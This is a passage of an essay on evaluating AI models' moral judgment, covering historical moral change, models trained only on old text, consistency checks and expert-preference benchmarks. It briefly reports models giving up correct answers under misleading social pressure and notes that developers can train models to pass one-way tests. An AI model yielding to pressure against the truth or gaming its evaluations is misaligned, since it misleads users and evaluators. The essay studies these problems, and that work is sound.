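In 1883 the English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" for the improvement of human heredity through selective breeding. Many doctors, scientists and social reformers supported it, confident that their views were scientific and ahead of public opinion. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia by eight votes to one. American states eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws, and most people now regard this as a grave injustice.

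Anyone who applied the delayed-verdict test in 1927 would have concluded that Galton was a visionary, because opinion had moved toward eugenics for more than forty years, just as it had moved toward abolition.

We remember Bentham's essay because opinion later moved toward its view. Suppose that 1,000 people in 1785 each held a moral view that their contemporaries found outrageous, and that later generations adopted 20 of these views. A historian looking for people ahead of their time will find 20. But only 2% of the views were adopted, so in 1785 the outrageousness of a view would have been a poor reason to accept it. At that rate, a machine that produced 200 outrageous moral judgments would eventually seem prophetic about four of them, even with no special insight.

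A fair test would score everything a judge said, including the failures. Bentham's record would include the Panopticon, his design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch every inmate. Many people now cite it as a symbol of oppressive surveillance.

### Abolition as the correction of a bias

Later agreement would be better evidence if we knew that people had changed their minds for good reasons. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson tries to show this for abolition. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarizes a lecture in which she starts with John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

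Newton had seen the slave trade firsthand, so ignorance can hardly explain why he once accepted it. Anderson argues that people reason badly about a practice when they profit from it and never have to answer its victims, and that a social movement can force them to reason better. A skeptic could reply that Newton followed the opinion around him both when he accepted the trade and when he opposed it. His change of mind fits either explanation, so Anderson's case depends on how the wider change in opinion came about.

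Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that people can test moral principles by living under them, and that these experiments are more likely to correct systematic bias when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. Societies that abolished slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, all had to try some form of free labor. In Jamaica, sugar production fell sharply after emancipation, as many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves. A planter could call that a failed experiment, but the freed people could answer that the point of freedom was to work for themselves.

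The example shows that it matters a great deal who interprets the result. It also suggests a way to tell abolition from eugenics without relying on which cause eventually won. Freed people took part in the argument about what should replace slavery, while the people whom American states sterilized had almost no say in the laws. If Anderson is right, abolition deserved more trust than eugenics even before later opinion had settled.

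But we still need a moral judgment to decide who counts as affected. Opponents of abortion would include the fetus and animal advocates would include pigs, neither of which can join the discussion. Abolition is also a single case, chosen by people who already knew how it ended.

### Huemer's argument from worldwide change

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, relies on a much broader pattern. Over the past few centuries, country after country has outlawed slavery, stopped using torture to investigate crimes and let women vote. Europe's annual murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. Huemer calls these changes liberal, meaning that they move toward greater respect for people's equality and dignity and less tolerance of needless violence and coercion.

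He argues that the changes are too consistent to be random, since they fit a single moral outlook, have continued for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are roughly correct and people are slowly discovering this, much as societies with different creation myths came to accept the same age for the Earth.

He proposes that in each generation a few people who are slightly less biased than the rest notice an error. They tend to argue better and to hold influential positions, so they shift opinion a little. The next reformers start from there, so no one has to see the whole truth. For example, John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, whose promises he thought worthless. Once most people had accepted toleration for other religions, it became easier to see that atheists deserved it too.

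If Huemer is right that reformers succeed by staying close to what their contemporaries already believe, a judge far ahead of its time would be hard to recognize. Locke could persuade readers of his own century, but Bentham did not dare to publish. A machine whose moral judgment was much better than ours might persuade nobody, and later moral change would take longer to confirm its judgments than those of a machine only slightly better than we are.

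### Progress as problem-solving

Some philosophers, including Philip Kitcher, think morality can improve without moving toward moral facts that exist independently of us. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) describes Kitcher's view that moral rules first helped people respond to one another's needs and cooperate, and that a new rule is progress if it solves such problems better than the old one did.

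Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that groups tend to be hostile to outsiders when disease, scarcity and violence threaten them, and can extend more moral concern to outsiders when they are secure. This would explain why so many moral changes happened together in prosperous societies, and it implies that they could reverse in hard times. Huemer considers a simpler version of the idea, in which personal wealth and security make people liberal, and objects that aristocrats had both and were usually the oppressors.

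If both sides agree on the problem, observers can check whether a rule solved it. A rule meant to stop feuds has worked if the killings stop. But eugenicists also believed they were solving a problem, and sterilization worked by their own measure, which was fewer births among people they considered unfit. They were wrong to choose that problem and to treat people as they did, and no one could learn this from birth records.

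### Why every age can look like progress

Suppose a society's morality consists of ten yes-or-no positions, and each century one of them, chosen at random, flips. Its people score earlier centuries by how many positions match their own. The century before theirs gets 9 out of 10. For *k* centuries back, the expected score is

5 + 5 × 0.8^*k*

which gives 8.2 for two centuries, 7.6 for three, 7.0 for four and 6.6 for five. From where these people stand, history climbs steadily from 6.6 to 10. People living five centuries later will see the same kind of climb toward their own values, although nothing has improved.

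Huemer recognizes the danger of assuming that our moral beliefs are correct and then concluding that our culture is especially good at finding moral truth, which he calls bootstrapping. He answers that random drift would not push separate societies in the same direction on so many issues. That is a good reply to the ten-position example, but the societies could have moved together for a reason unrelated to moral truth.

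People can also think better of the past than of the present. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants in Britain and the United States initially thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Half of them then talked to a language model trained on text from before the 1930s and tried to predict its moral opinions, for example of a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support her. Their average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who did the same with GPT-5.5, a modern model, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The models also differ in ability and style, so the age of their training text may not explain the whole difference. Still, it seems people can admire their ancestors' character in general and think less of them after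 hearing specific opinions from the period.

### Other causes of agreement

Hopster argues that Huemer's trends have causes that would have operated whether or not liberal values are correct, such as shared technology, closer economic ties, upbringing and the need for cooperation between societies that deal with one another. The trends also influenced each other. Many founders of the American women's suffrage movement had first campaigned against slavery, so the two movements did not reach their views independently.

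Some of the agreement came about by force. After abolishing its own slave trade, Britain used its navy for decades to suppress other countries' trade. Once a powerful country has imposed its view, taught it in schools and written the histories, later generations' approval is only weak evidence that the view was right.

Abolition may also have depended on luck. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces organized abolitionism in Britain to circumstances that the American Revolution created. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, which also interviewed him, his main evidence is that people in many civilizations questioned slavery, but a lasting movement to ban it began only once. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such movements to have arisen independently.

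The abolitionists could have been right even if they succeeded by luck, just as a scientific discovery made by accident can be true. But the role of luck weakens Huemer's claim that the injustice of slavery made its abolition predictable. It also exposes a flaw in the delayed verdict. Critics of slavery in ancient societies never saw opinion change. If the American Revolution had gone differently, the British abolitionists might not have seen it either, and their arguments would have been just as good.

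The trend is disputed. Hopster thinks that selection bias and a Western perspective exaggerate it, and mentions countries that have recently become less liberal, but considers it too well supported to dismiss. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, cite research that used surveys from the past four decades and found values diverging worldwide. They also note that several former Soviet republics returned to more traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. Four decades of surveys cannot refute a trend that Huemer measures in centuries, and no country has made slavery legal again. But these findings make it unsafe to assume that opinion on today's disputes will keep moving in one direction.

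### Williams on moral catastrophes we have not noticed

Judging by later moral views also requires choosing which date's views to use, and there is no better reason to choose the present than 1927. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two reasons to think that our society is committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it.

The first is the record of other societies. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Nearly every society has had moral blind spots this large, and many people who did terrible things apparently believed they were doing right. Williams thinks some Nazis sincerely expected their actions to improve humanity. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right, especially since our parents' generation clearly did not.

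The second reason is the number of ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as our treatment of prisoners or of the world's poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If these judgments are independent, the chance that we are right about all 15 is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that at least one of them is a catastrophe. Nobody measured the 95%, and a single mistake could affect several of the judgments. But Williams considers the estimate conservative, because a full list would be much longer and some of the possible errors exclude each other. For example, we may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, so avoiding one mistake can mean making the other.

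If Williams is right, people's current moral opinions are a flawed standard for testing a machine, because a machine that agreed with us about everything would almost certainly be wrong about something. But this doesn't support any particular disagreement with us, since our errors could lie in either direction. If we are wrong about abortion, for example, we might be allowing too much or too little.

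### An experiment with a date-limited model

We can't wait two centuries to grade a language model, but we can try to put it in the position of someone who lived two centuries ago. The experiment would work like this:

1. Researchers train a model only on text written up to a certain date, say 1900.
2. Before they question it, they choose a list of moral issues. The list includes issues on which opinion later changed, issues on which it stayed the same, causes that failed, and causes such as eugenics that first won and then lost.
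3. They ask the model what is right on each issue and, separately, what it expects people to think in 1930 and in 2000.
4. They compare its answers with later opinion, and with the answers that people gave at the time.

Without the third and fourth kinds of issue, a model could do well by endorsing every reform described in its training data. The comparison with people of the time matters because many of them supported votes for women in 1900. A model that did the same would be repeating an existing view, which is less impressive than identifying something its contemporaries had missed.

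Old opinion polls could supply some of the questions. The item about married women in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues comes from a 1936 poll, and pollsters have repeated some such questions over the decades. For periods before the 1930s, researchers would have to infer public opinion from laws and from what literate people wrote.

### ProgressGym

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to this experiment so far. The researchers worried that language models trained on today's preferences would entrench today's moral mistakes, so they set out to train models on how values change. They used 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 to make a smaller and a larger language model for each of nine centuries, as stand-ins for the people of that time. They described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas,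 values and worldviews.

They then set three tasks for methods of training an AI system. In the first, the system has to keep up with the changing values of the century models. In the second, it has to anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the simulated people also learn from the system's answers, and its score depends on whether their values end up closer to those of later centuries.

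Some of the methods trained the system on each century's preferences in turn. Others projected the trend forward. If simulated people preferred one answer 40% of the time in one century and 50% in the next, such a method could train the system as if the figure would soon be 60%.

On the second task, anticipating the future, projecting the trend did not reliably help. Qiu and colleagues tried each approach with two standard ways of training on preferences. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to predict what people prefer, the more sophisticated projection scored 29.5 and simply following scored 23.3. With direct preference optimization, which skips that step, the same projection scored 30.1, while following, which makes no forecast, got the highest score on the task, 31.7. Each score is the better of two versions.

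Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They found that the century models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and nearly all the text was in English. A more basic problem with using the results as a delayed verdict is that the researchers built every century model from Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text. The eighteenth-century model had therefore been exposed to writing about how the dispute over slavery ended.

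### Models trained only on old text

Newer projects train models from scratch on old text only. For *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a model on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. Yakura and colleagues used this model. To test how unexpected later events were, Levine and colleagues measured how probable the wording of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events was under the model. The wording was less probable for events after 1930 than for earlier ones, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s.

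*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) runs the same test on a smaller model, TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Events after the model's cutoff were again more surprising to it, while a modern model showed little difference between periods. These tests check that a model lacks information about later events, but they don't show whether it can predict them. Neither team tested whether its model anticipates moral change.

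The models may also be too weak for the task. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3% right and talkie 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for a modern model less than a third of talkie's size. Some of this gap comes from questions that depend on knowledge from after 1930. But if a model this weak failed to reach Bentham's conclusion, we would learn little about whether a strong one could.

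Most of these projects use English, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840. With enough such models, researchers could check whether those trained on texts from different traditions anticipated the same changes.

### How later texts leak in

Old documents often contain newer material. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalog entries and web addresses from scanned books, and they report that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training texts were supposed to end in 1930. Levine and colleagues list misdated documents, modern introductions and modern footnotes as possible causes.

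A modern introduction contaminates a moral test more than a stray modern fact does. An editor who reprints an 1850s defense of slavery will probably condemn it in the preface, which gives the model the later verdict together with the question. Dating Bentham's essay by when he wrote it would cause a different problem, because a model with a cutoff of 1800 would learn from an argument that almost nobody could read then.

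Modern values can also enter a model when developers teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to rate talkie's replies and another to chat with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably affects talkie's behavior, and an earlier version talked in lists after the training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training TypewriterLM on replies made almost entirely of words from a passage written before 1914, though Claude helped write some of the questions.

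Researchers can detect leaked facts by asking a model trained on text up to 1900 who was president in 1936, but leaked attitudes are much harder to detect. If the model objects to eugenics, it may have learned the objection from critics of the time, reasoned its way there, or picked up a modern habit of sounding fair.

Asking a current model to imagine an earlier date doesn't solve the problem, because the model keeps what it learned about later events. Even with that advantage, current models describe changes in values poorly. Daryani and colleagues compared four of them with surveys from 40 countries. The models understated how much values had changed and seldom reproduced cases in which a country's values had reversed direction. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), a model asked about the importance of religion in India in different years moved in the opposite direction from the survey answers.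 A forecaster that misses reversals would be especially likely to misjudge eugenics, because support for it had grown for decades.

### Predicting a change is not endorsing it

Suppose a model trained on text up to 1900 forecasts that by 1930 more countries will let women vote and more American states will sterilize people they consider unfit. Both forecasts are correct. But if the model also rates both changes as morally right, we would call it half wrong, and if it rates the sterilizations as a terrible mistake, we would admire its answer for departing from the trend it had predicted.

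ProgressGym's second task would not distinguish these models, because it rewards closeness to later values, whatever they are. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which direction is progress. This keeps their own opinions out of the scoring, but a system then earns points for anticipating a moral decline.

If we credit the model for rejecting eugenics, we face McGrath's problem, because a good score shows only that the model agrees with us. That agreement would still be informative if the model had reached our views on slavery, homosexuality and eugenics from texts whose authors mostly disagreed, without leakage and more often than the best people of the time. It would then have moved beyond its labelers in a direction we approve of. Anyone who trusts present opinion on those three questions would have some reason to take successor models' disagreements with us seriously,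 but the result would not help persuade someone who thinks our age has gone morally wrong.

### Running the five tests

Later opinion is only partly independent of the parties to a moral dispute. People born in 1950 took no part in the dispute over slavery, but they grew up in a society shaped by the side that won.

Hardly anyone would agree beforehand to let later moral opinion decide whether they were right. The judges who sentenced men to hang in 1785 would not have accepted the verdict of the public of 1967, and few of us would promise to adopt whatever people believe in 2200. That promise would be reasonable only if we had some assurance about how those beliefs will form, for instance that the people affected will have a say, as Anderson recommends.

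The verdict of later moral change comes too late for most purposes. Bentham had been dead for 135 years when the law changed. A date-limited model avoids the delay for old disputes, but not for current ones.

Later moral change can test earlier judgments only where opinion has changed and then settled. It can't test judgments about presumed consent for organ donation, where people still disagree, and it can't reveal an error that every generation so far has shared.

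The last test is whether the judgment affects its own verdict. Bentham's essay does unusually well here because it was first published in 1978 (one account gives 1931), after the law had changed, and can hardly have caused the reform. The abolitionists changed opinion on purpose. A chatbot that gives moral advice to millions of people might do the same, and if they came to share its views, their agreement would mostly reflect its influence. Hiding its answers, as in the year-long test of reflection, would prevent this, but then nobody could act on them until opinion had settled.

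## Judging moral judgment when no verdict is available

A company that releases a language model cannot wait 180 years, as happened with Bentham's essay, to learn how people will judge its moral answers. Ethics has no equivalent of the tablebase in chess or the biopsy in medicine. The substitutes depend on opinion, come too late or leave the disputed cases unresolved. People draw at least four conclusions from this, and each suggests a different way of testing a model.

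### Four conclusions from the missing verdict

One conclusion is that human judgment has to remain the standard, because even if a machine judged better than we do, we could not recognize it. Any case for replacing that standard would have to convince people, who would assess it using the same judgment they were being asked to give up. Deference may also be hard to undo. If hospitals follow a model with a mistaken view of consent for long enough, there may be few people left who would notice the mistake. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, takes a similar position and uses human judgment as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify, because nothing better is available. The drawback of this policy is that it preserves human mistakes. For example, a model graded against English opinion in 1785 would have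 been marked down for agreeing with Bentham that sex between men should not be punished.

Others conclude that there is nothing for a machine to be superior at. Chess players always knew that a forced win, or a defense that held against everything, would settle whether two bishops beat a knight. Nobody can describe a discovery that would settle how much the wishes of the dead should count. If moral judgments express commitments, as expressivists think, there is no such discovery to make. People who hold this view can still test whether a model gets facts wrong, contradicts itself or recommends something that its user would reject on reflection. They would only object to calling a model without these faults superhuman.

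Partial checks may together justify some confidence in a model's moral judgment, even if none is enough alone. Doctors often treat patients without a biopsy by combining symptoms, a blood test and the patient's history. Similarly, a model that gets clear cases right, predicts the effects of policies well and points out considerations that people then accept has earned more confidence than one that does none of this. But doctors know from past biopsies how often each symptom goes with the disease. Nobody has comparable data linking these checks to good moral judgment, so we can't say how much confidence they justify.

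The boldest conclusion is that a model with a proven record in fields where its answers can be checked deserves some trust in fields where they can't. Mathematicians who have watched a program prove one theorem after another have reason to take its next conjecture seriously before anyone has a proof. Moral reasoning draws on some of the same skills, such as following a long argument or noticing that a fact matters. If a model has repeatedly been right when experts first thought it was wrong, its moral disagreements seem to deserve more weight than a stranger's. Whether this holds depends on how far skill in checkable fields carries over to ethics.

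### Does a good record carry over?

Skill does not always carry over, even within one game. KataGo beats every professional at ordinary Go but missed rings of stones that an amateur would have seen. Language models have gaps too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. Two of the models lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

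Kim and Flanigan (2026) came closer to testing moral judgment in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They asked nine models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o, two-choice questions about facts and morality. Then they asked again, adding that experts or most people favored one of the answers, without giving a reason. A model that knows a subject should give in more often when the pressure is toward the right answer than toward the wrong one.

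GPT-4o was selective about pressure on factual questions, giving up 6.4% of its right answers under strong misleading pressure and correcting 20.9% of its wrong ones under strong helpful pressure. On moral questions the figures were 13.1% and 15.3%, so the direction of the pressure hardly mattered. Across the nine models, those that did better on factual questions were also more selective about pressure on those questions, but they were no more selective on moral ones.

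The study shows that factual skill did not bring agreement with the labels of a moral benchmark called ETHICS, but not that it failed to bring moral skill. The study counted a moral answer as right if it matched those labels, and the models' answers did so only 50.3% of the time on average, about as often as random guesses would. ETHICS consists mostly of clear-cut cases, so such scores from all nine models could point to a fault in the question format or the answer key. And if a model's answers are unrelated to the labels to begin with, there is little reason to expect it to accept pressure toward them.

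The failures of KataGo and of the models in Hong's test are clearer because people could examine the work and see what was wrong. In ethics, a model's skill could transfer or fail to transfer without anyone noticing. A record in mathematics is a good reason to trust a model's deductions from moral premises, because the task is nearly the same, but a much weaker reason to trust its choice of premises.

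### Tests that can only expose a bad judge

The test on clear moral cases can show that a machine's judgment is faulty, but a machine that passes may still judge unclear cases badly. Similarly, a smoke detector that stays silent when someone holds a burning match under it is broken, but one that sounds may still fail in a real fire.

Suppose that a good judge has a 95% chance of passing some test and a bad one has a 60% chance, and that before the test we think either equally likely. If the judge fails, the probability that it is a good one falls from 50% to

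0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%

If it passes, the probability rises only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

Developers can also train a model to pass the test. If bad judges then pass 95% of the time, as good judges do, a pass leaves the probability that the model is a good judge at 50%.

Consistency checks are the most developed tests of this kind. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for machines that surpass their evaluators. They argued that even when nobody knows the right answers, we may know a rule that the right answers must obey, and a machine that breaks the rule has made a mistake somewhere.

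"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests for contradictions in models' judgments in chess, forecasting and law. Swapping White's and Black's positions, along with the player to move, leaves a chess problem the same, but a superhuman engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent in ways like this. A sports record can only improve over time, but GPT-4 forecast records that got better and then worse again. In law, a program that made bail decisions released one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The models are long out of date, but the method does not depend on them.

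The chess rule follows from the laws of the game and the sports rule from what a record is, but the bail rule rests on a view about what should count against a defendant. Most people would accept that view, but many consistency checks in ethics need a more controversial assumption about which differences are irrelevant. An evaluator who sees no moral difference between killing someone and letting someone die will mark a model as inconsistent for treating them differently, though the model's answers may reflect a distinction that the evaluator overlooked. The safest checks change something that nobody thinks matters, such as the order of the options.

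It is possible to say exactly how much such a check proves. Ask a model each yes-or-no question twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. Whenever its answer changes, one of the two answers must be wrong, provided the question has one right answer. If the model changes its answer on a share *f* of the questions, then at least half that share of all its answers are wrong:

accuracy ≤ 1 − *f* / 2

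A model that changes its answer on 20% of questions can therefore be right at most 90% of the time. The check sets no lower limit on accuracy, because a model that gives the wrong answer in both orders every time is perfectly consistent.

### Training that made moral answers steadier

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind show that consistency can be a poor guide to quality. They hoped to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, such as *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfill both conflicting duties. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote arguments about each dilemma in batches of eight. The same model then compared them in pairs, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the winners.

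After training, the model wrote "must" and "should" more often and hedged less. On 680 deliberately ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. By the formula above, its highest possible accuracy on these scenarios rose from about 93% to 97%.

The model's accuracy on a different test fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. For each of 709 classical fables, and for altered versions of them, the model had to choose the moral from five options, one of which the benchmark's creators had marked as correct. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call this the only one of their benchmarks with unambiguous right answers, but those answers are about what a story teaches. A reader can correctly identify a fable's lesson and still think it is bad advice. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the model got slightly worse at interpreting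 fables, not that its moral views got worse.

The researchers also ran a test that needs no answer key. They gave the model everyday conflicts told from each side in turn and counted how often it sided with whoever was telling the story. The rate barely changed with training, from 45.3% to 44.0%. After training, the order of the options no longer affected the model's judgments, but who told the story still did, so a developer who checked only the order would have thought the model much improved. The trained model also accepted the assumptions in users' questions somewhat more often than before.

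Steadiness in one role did not carry over to another. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, swapping their order changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%. The experiment used three versions of one small model, each trained once, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. But all three versions became steadier on the ambiguous scenarios and less accurate on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would hide the risk of using such a model as a moral adviser.

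### Advice that people preferred

Researchers can ask people which moral advice they find better, rather than look for errors in it. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

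The word "perceived" in the title is accurate, because participants who rate advice as correct are reporting that they agree with it or find it convincing. They could easily rate a pleasant but wrong answer from GPT-4o above an unwelcome but right one from Appiah. A newspaper columnist also writes to interest thousands of readers, while a chatbot can concentrate on helping one. The ratings do not measure the quality of the advice, but the study is good evidence that people will accept moral advice from a model as readily as from a well-known ethicist, which makes that quality more important.

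### When expert preferences are the only key

Research proposals are a useful parallel to moral questions because people have to choose between them long before anyone knows which will work. For the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

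At first, two researchers who had compared the same proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time, about as often as chance. When researchers still felt strongly confident in a judgment after discussion, colleagues outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one such researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the label, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

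Fable 5 needed extended reasoning to agree with the labels 60% of the time. At its lowest effort setting, it agreed only 48% of the time. The lowest-scoring model agreed about 41% of the time.

It is tempting to conclude that the models have poor judgment. But Fable 5's score means that it agreed with the labels on about 55 of the 92 pairs and disagreed on about 37. If the researchers were right about most of the 37, Fable 5 is the worse judge. If Fable 5 was right about 19 or more, it is the better one. Its score is 60% in both cases. A score far below chance is just as ambiguous. It would mean that the model had noticed something the researchers cared about and consistently preferred the opposite, which could be a mistake on either side. (A few points below chance mean nothing, since the margin of error for 92 pairs is about ten points.)

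The one-way tests give some reason to side with the researchers. Changing the order of the proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is a fault regardless of who is right about the proposals. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, though everyone had been instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' agreement with the labels rose by 17 points on 18 pairs.

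The researchers had faults as well. Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons for disagreement and found that 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% from not knowing about earlier work, both of which discussion can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. If most researchers in the field share the same wrong expectation, discussion will strengthen it.

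Models may judge research better where measurements can replace the researchers' preferences as the answer key. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors expected models to become much better at judging such research, but said it was uncertain how well the skill would carry over to research that is hard to check. A model's record on moral questions raises the same doubt, because it may not carry over to moral questions that are hard to check.

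The parallel with ethics ends here, because someone could in principle carry out both proposals in each of the 37 disputed pairs. People would still have to judge which results were more important, but they would know which experiments had worked. No experiment can show which side of a dispute about consent is right.

### What evaluators can do instead

An evaluator who can't find out who is right can still learn from the disputes, starting with faults in the answer key. Models scored poorly on MoReBench, a benchmark in which professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that the points should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

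Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write such lists, and the three strongest covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They take this as a sign of moral understanding, but a much weaker model with eight billion parameters covered 86%. Since weak and strong models do equally well, the score probably measures how many considerations a model lists more than how well it judges which ones matter. Correcting the key was worthwhile, but the benchmark still does not provide a verdict.

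Evaluators can also send disputed answers to new reviewers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models propose research based on the literature available in 2025, then compared their proposals with human papers published in 2026. Some of the models' ideas appeared in no human paper, which could mean that the ideas were weak or that everyone had overlooked them. Experts who did not know where the proposals came from rated these ideas lowest. This makes it less likely that researchers had overlooked good ideas, although the experts may share those researchers' tastes.

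For moral questions, a review might go as follows. Suppose a model and a panel answer 500 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 90. The evaluator hides who gave which answer, shows each side the other's reasons, and asks whether either now sees a mistake of its own. The numbers are invented:

| Result of the review | Disputes |
|---|---|
| The panel accepts that it misread the case or missed a fact | 20 |
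| The model misread the case or got a fact wrong | 25 |
| Both sides understood the case and still disagree | 45 |

Along with the agreement rate of 82%, the evaluator should report that the model was right in 20 disputes, the panel was right in 25, and 45 remain unresolved. If the model was right in all the unresolved disputes, it leads the panel by 65 to 25, or eight percentage points over the whole test. If the panel was right in all of them, the model trails by 70 to 20, or ten points. The review found 45 definite mistakes, but it doesn't establish which side judges better.

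It should also include some of the 410 agreed answers, since both sides can make the same mistake. If reviewers find an oversight in 3 of 50 agreed answers chosen at random, there are probably about 25 among the 410.

Readers need to know who the panel members were, how often they agreed, and how much time and discussion they had. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked over their judgments while the models had not. The author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked over their judgments. It also helps to report how often the model changed its answer when the evaluator reversed the options or told the story from the other side.

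Few evaluators can review every dispute between the model and its labelers. The most promising are those in which the model's answer stays the same when the wording changes and the model gives a reason that someone can check, such as a danger to a patient that the labelers never mentioned. If the answer changes each time, there is no stable disagreement to review. Disputes that divided the panel also deserve attention, because the label depends on who happened to be on it. When a wrong answer could seriously harm someone, a reviewer should look even if the model's reason seems weak.

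Developers often train the next model on the corrected labels. They can safely correct the 20 labels that the panel withdrew. If they train on the panel's side of the 45 unresolved disputes, the model will learn to give those answers whether or not they are right, and it will score higher on later tests against the same panel. They could instead mark these cases as disputed and train the model to explain both positions. That is also a moral choice, since on some questions one side doesn't deserve to be presented, but it keeps the disagreement visible to users.

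An evaluator should not describe the model in this example as either superhuman at ethics or worse than people. The 45 unresolved disputes should not count as the model's errors, as they do in an ordinary accuracy score. The evaluator should claim only what was measured, such as that people liked the model's advice or that its answers did not depend on the order of the options.
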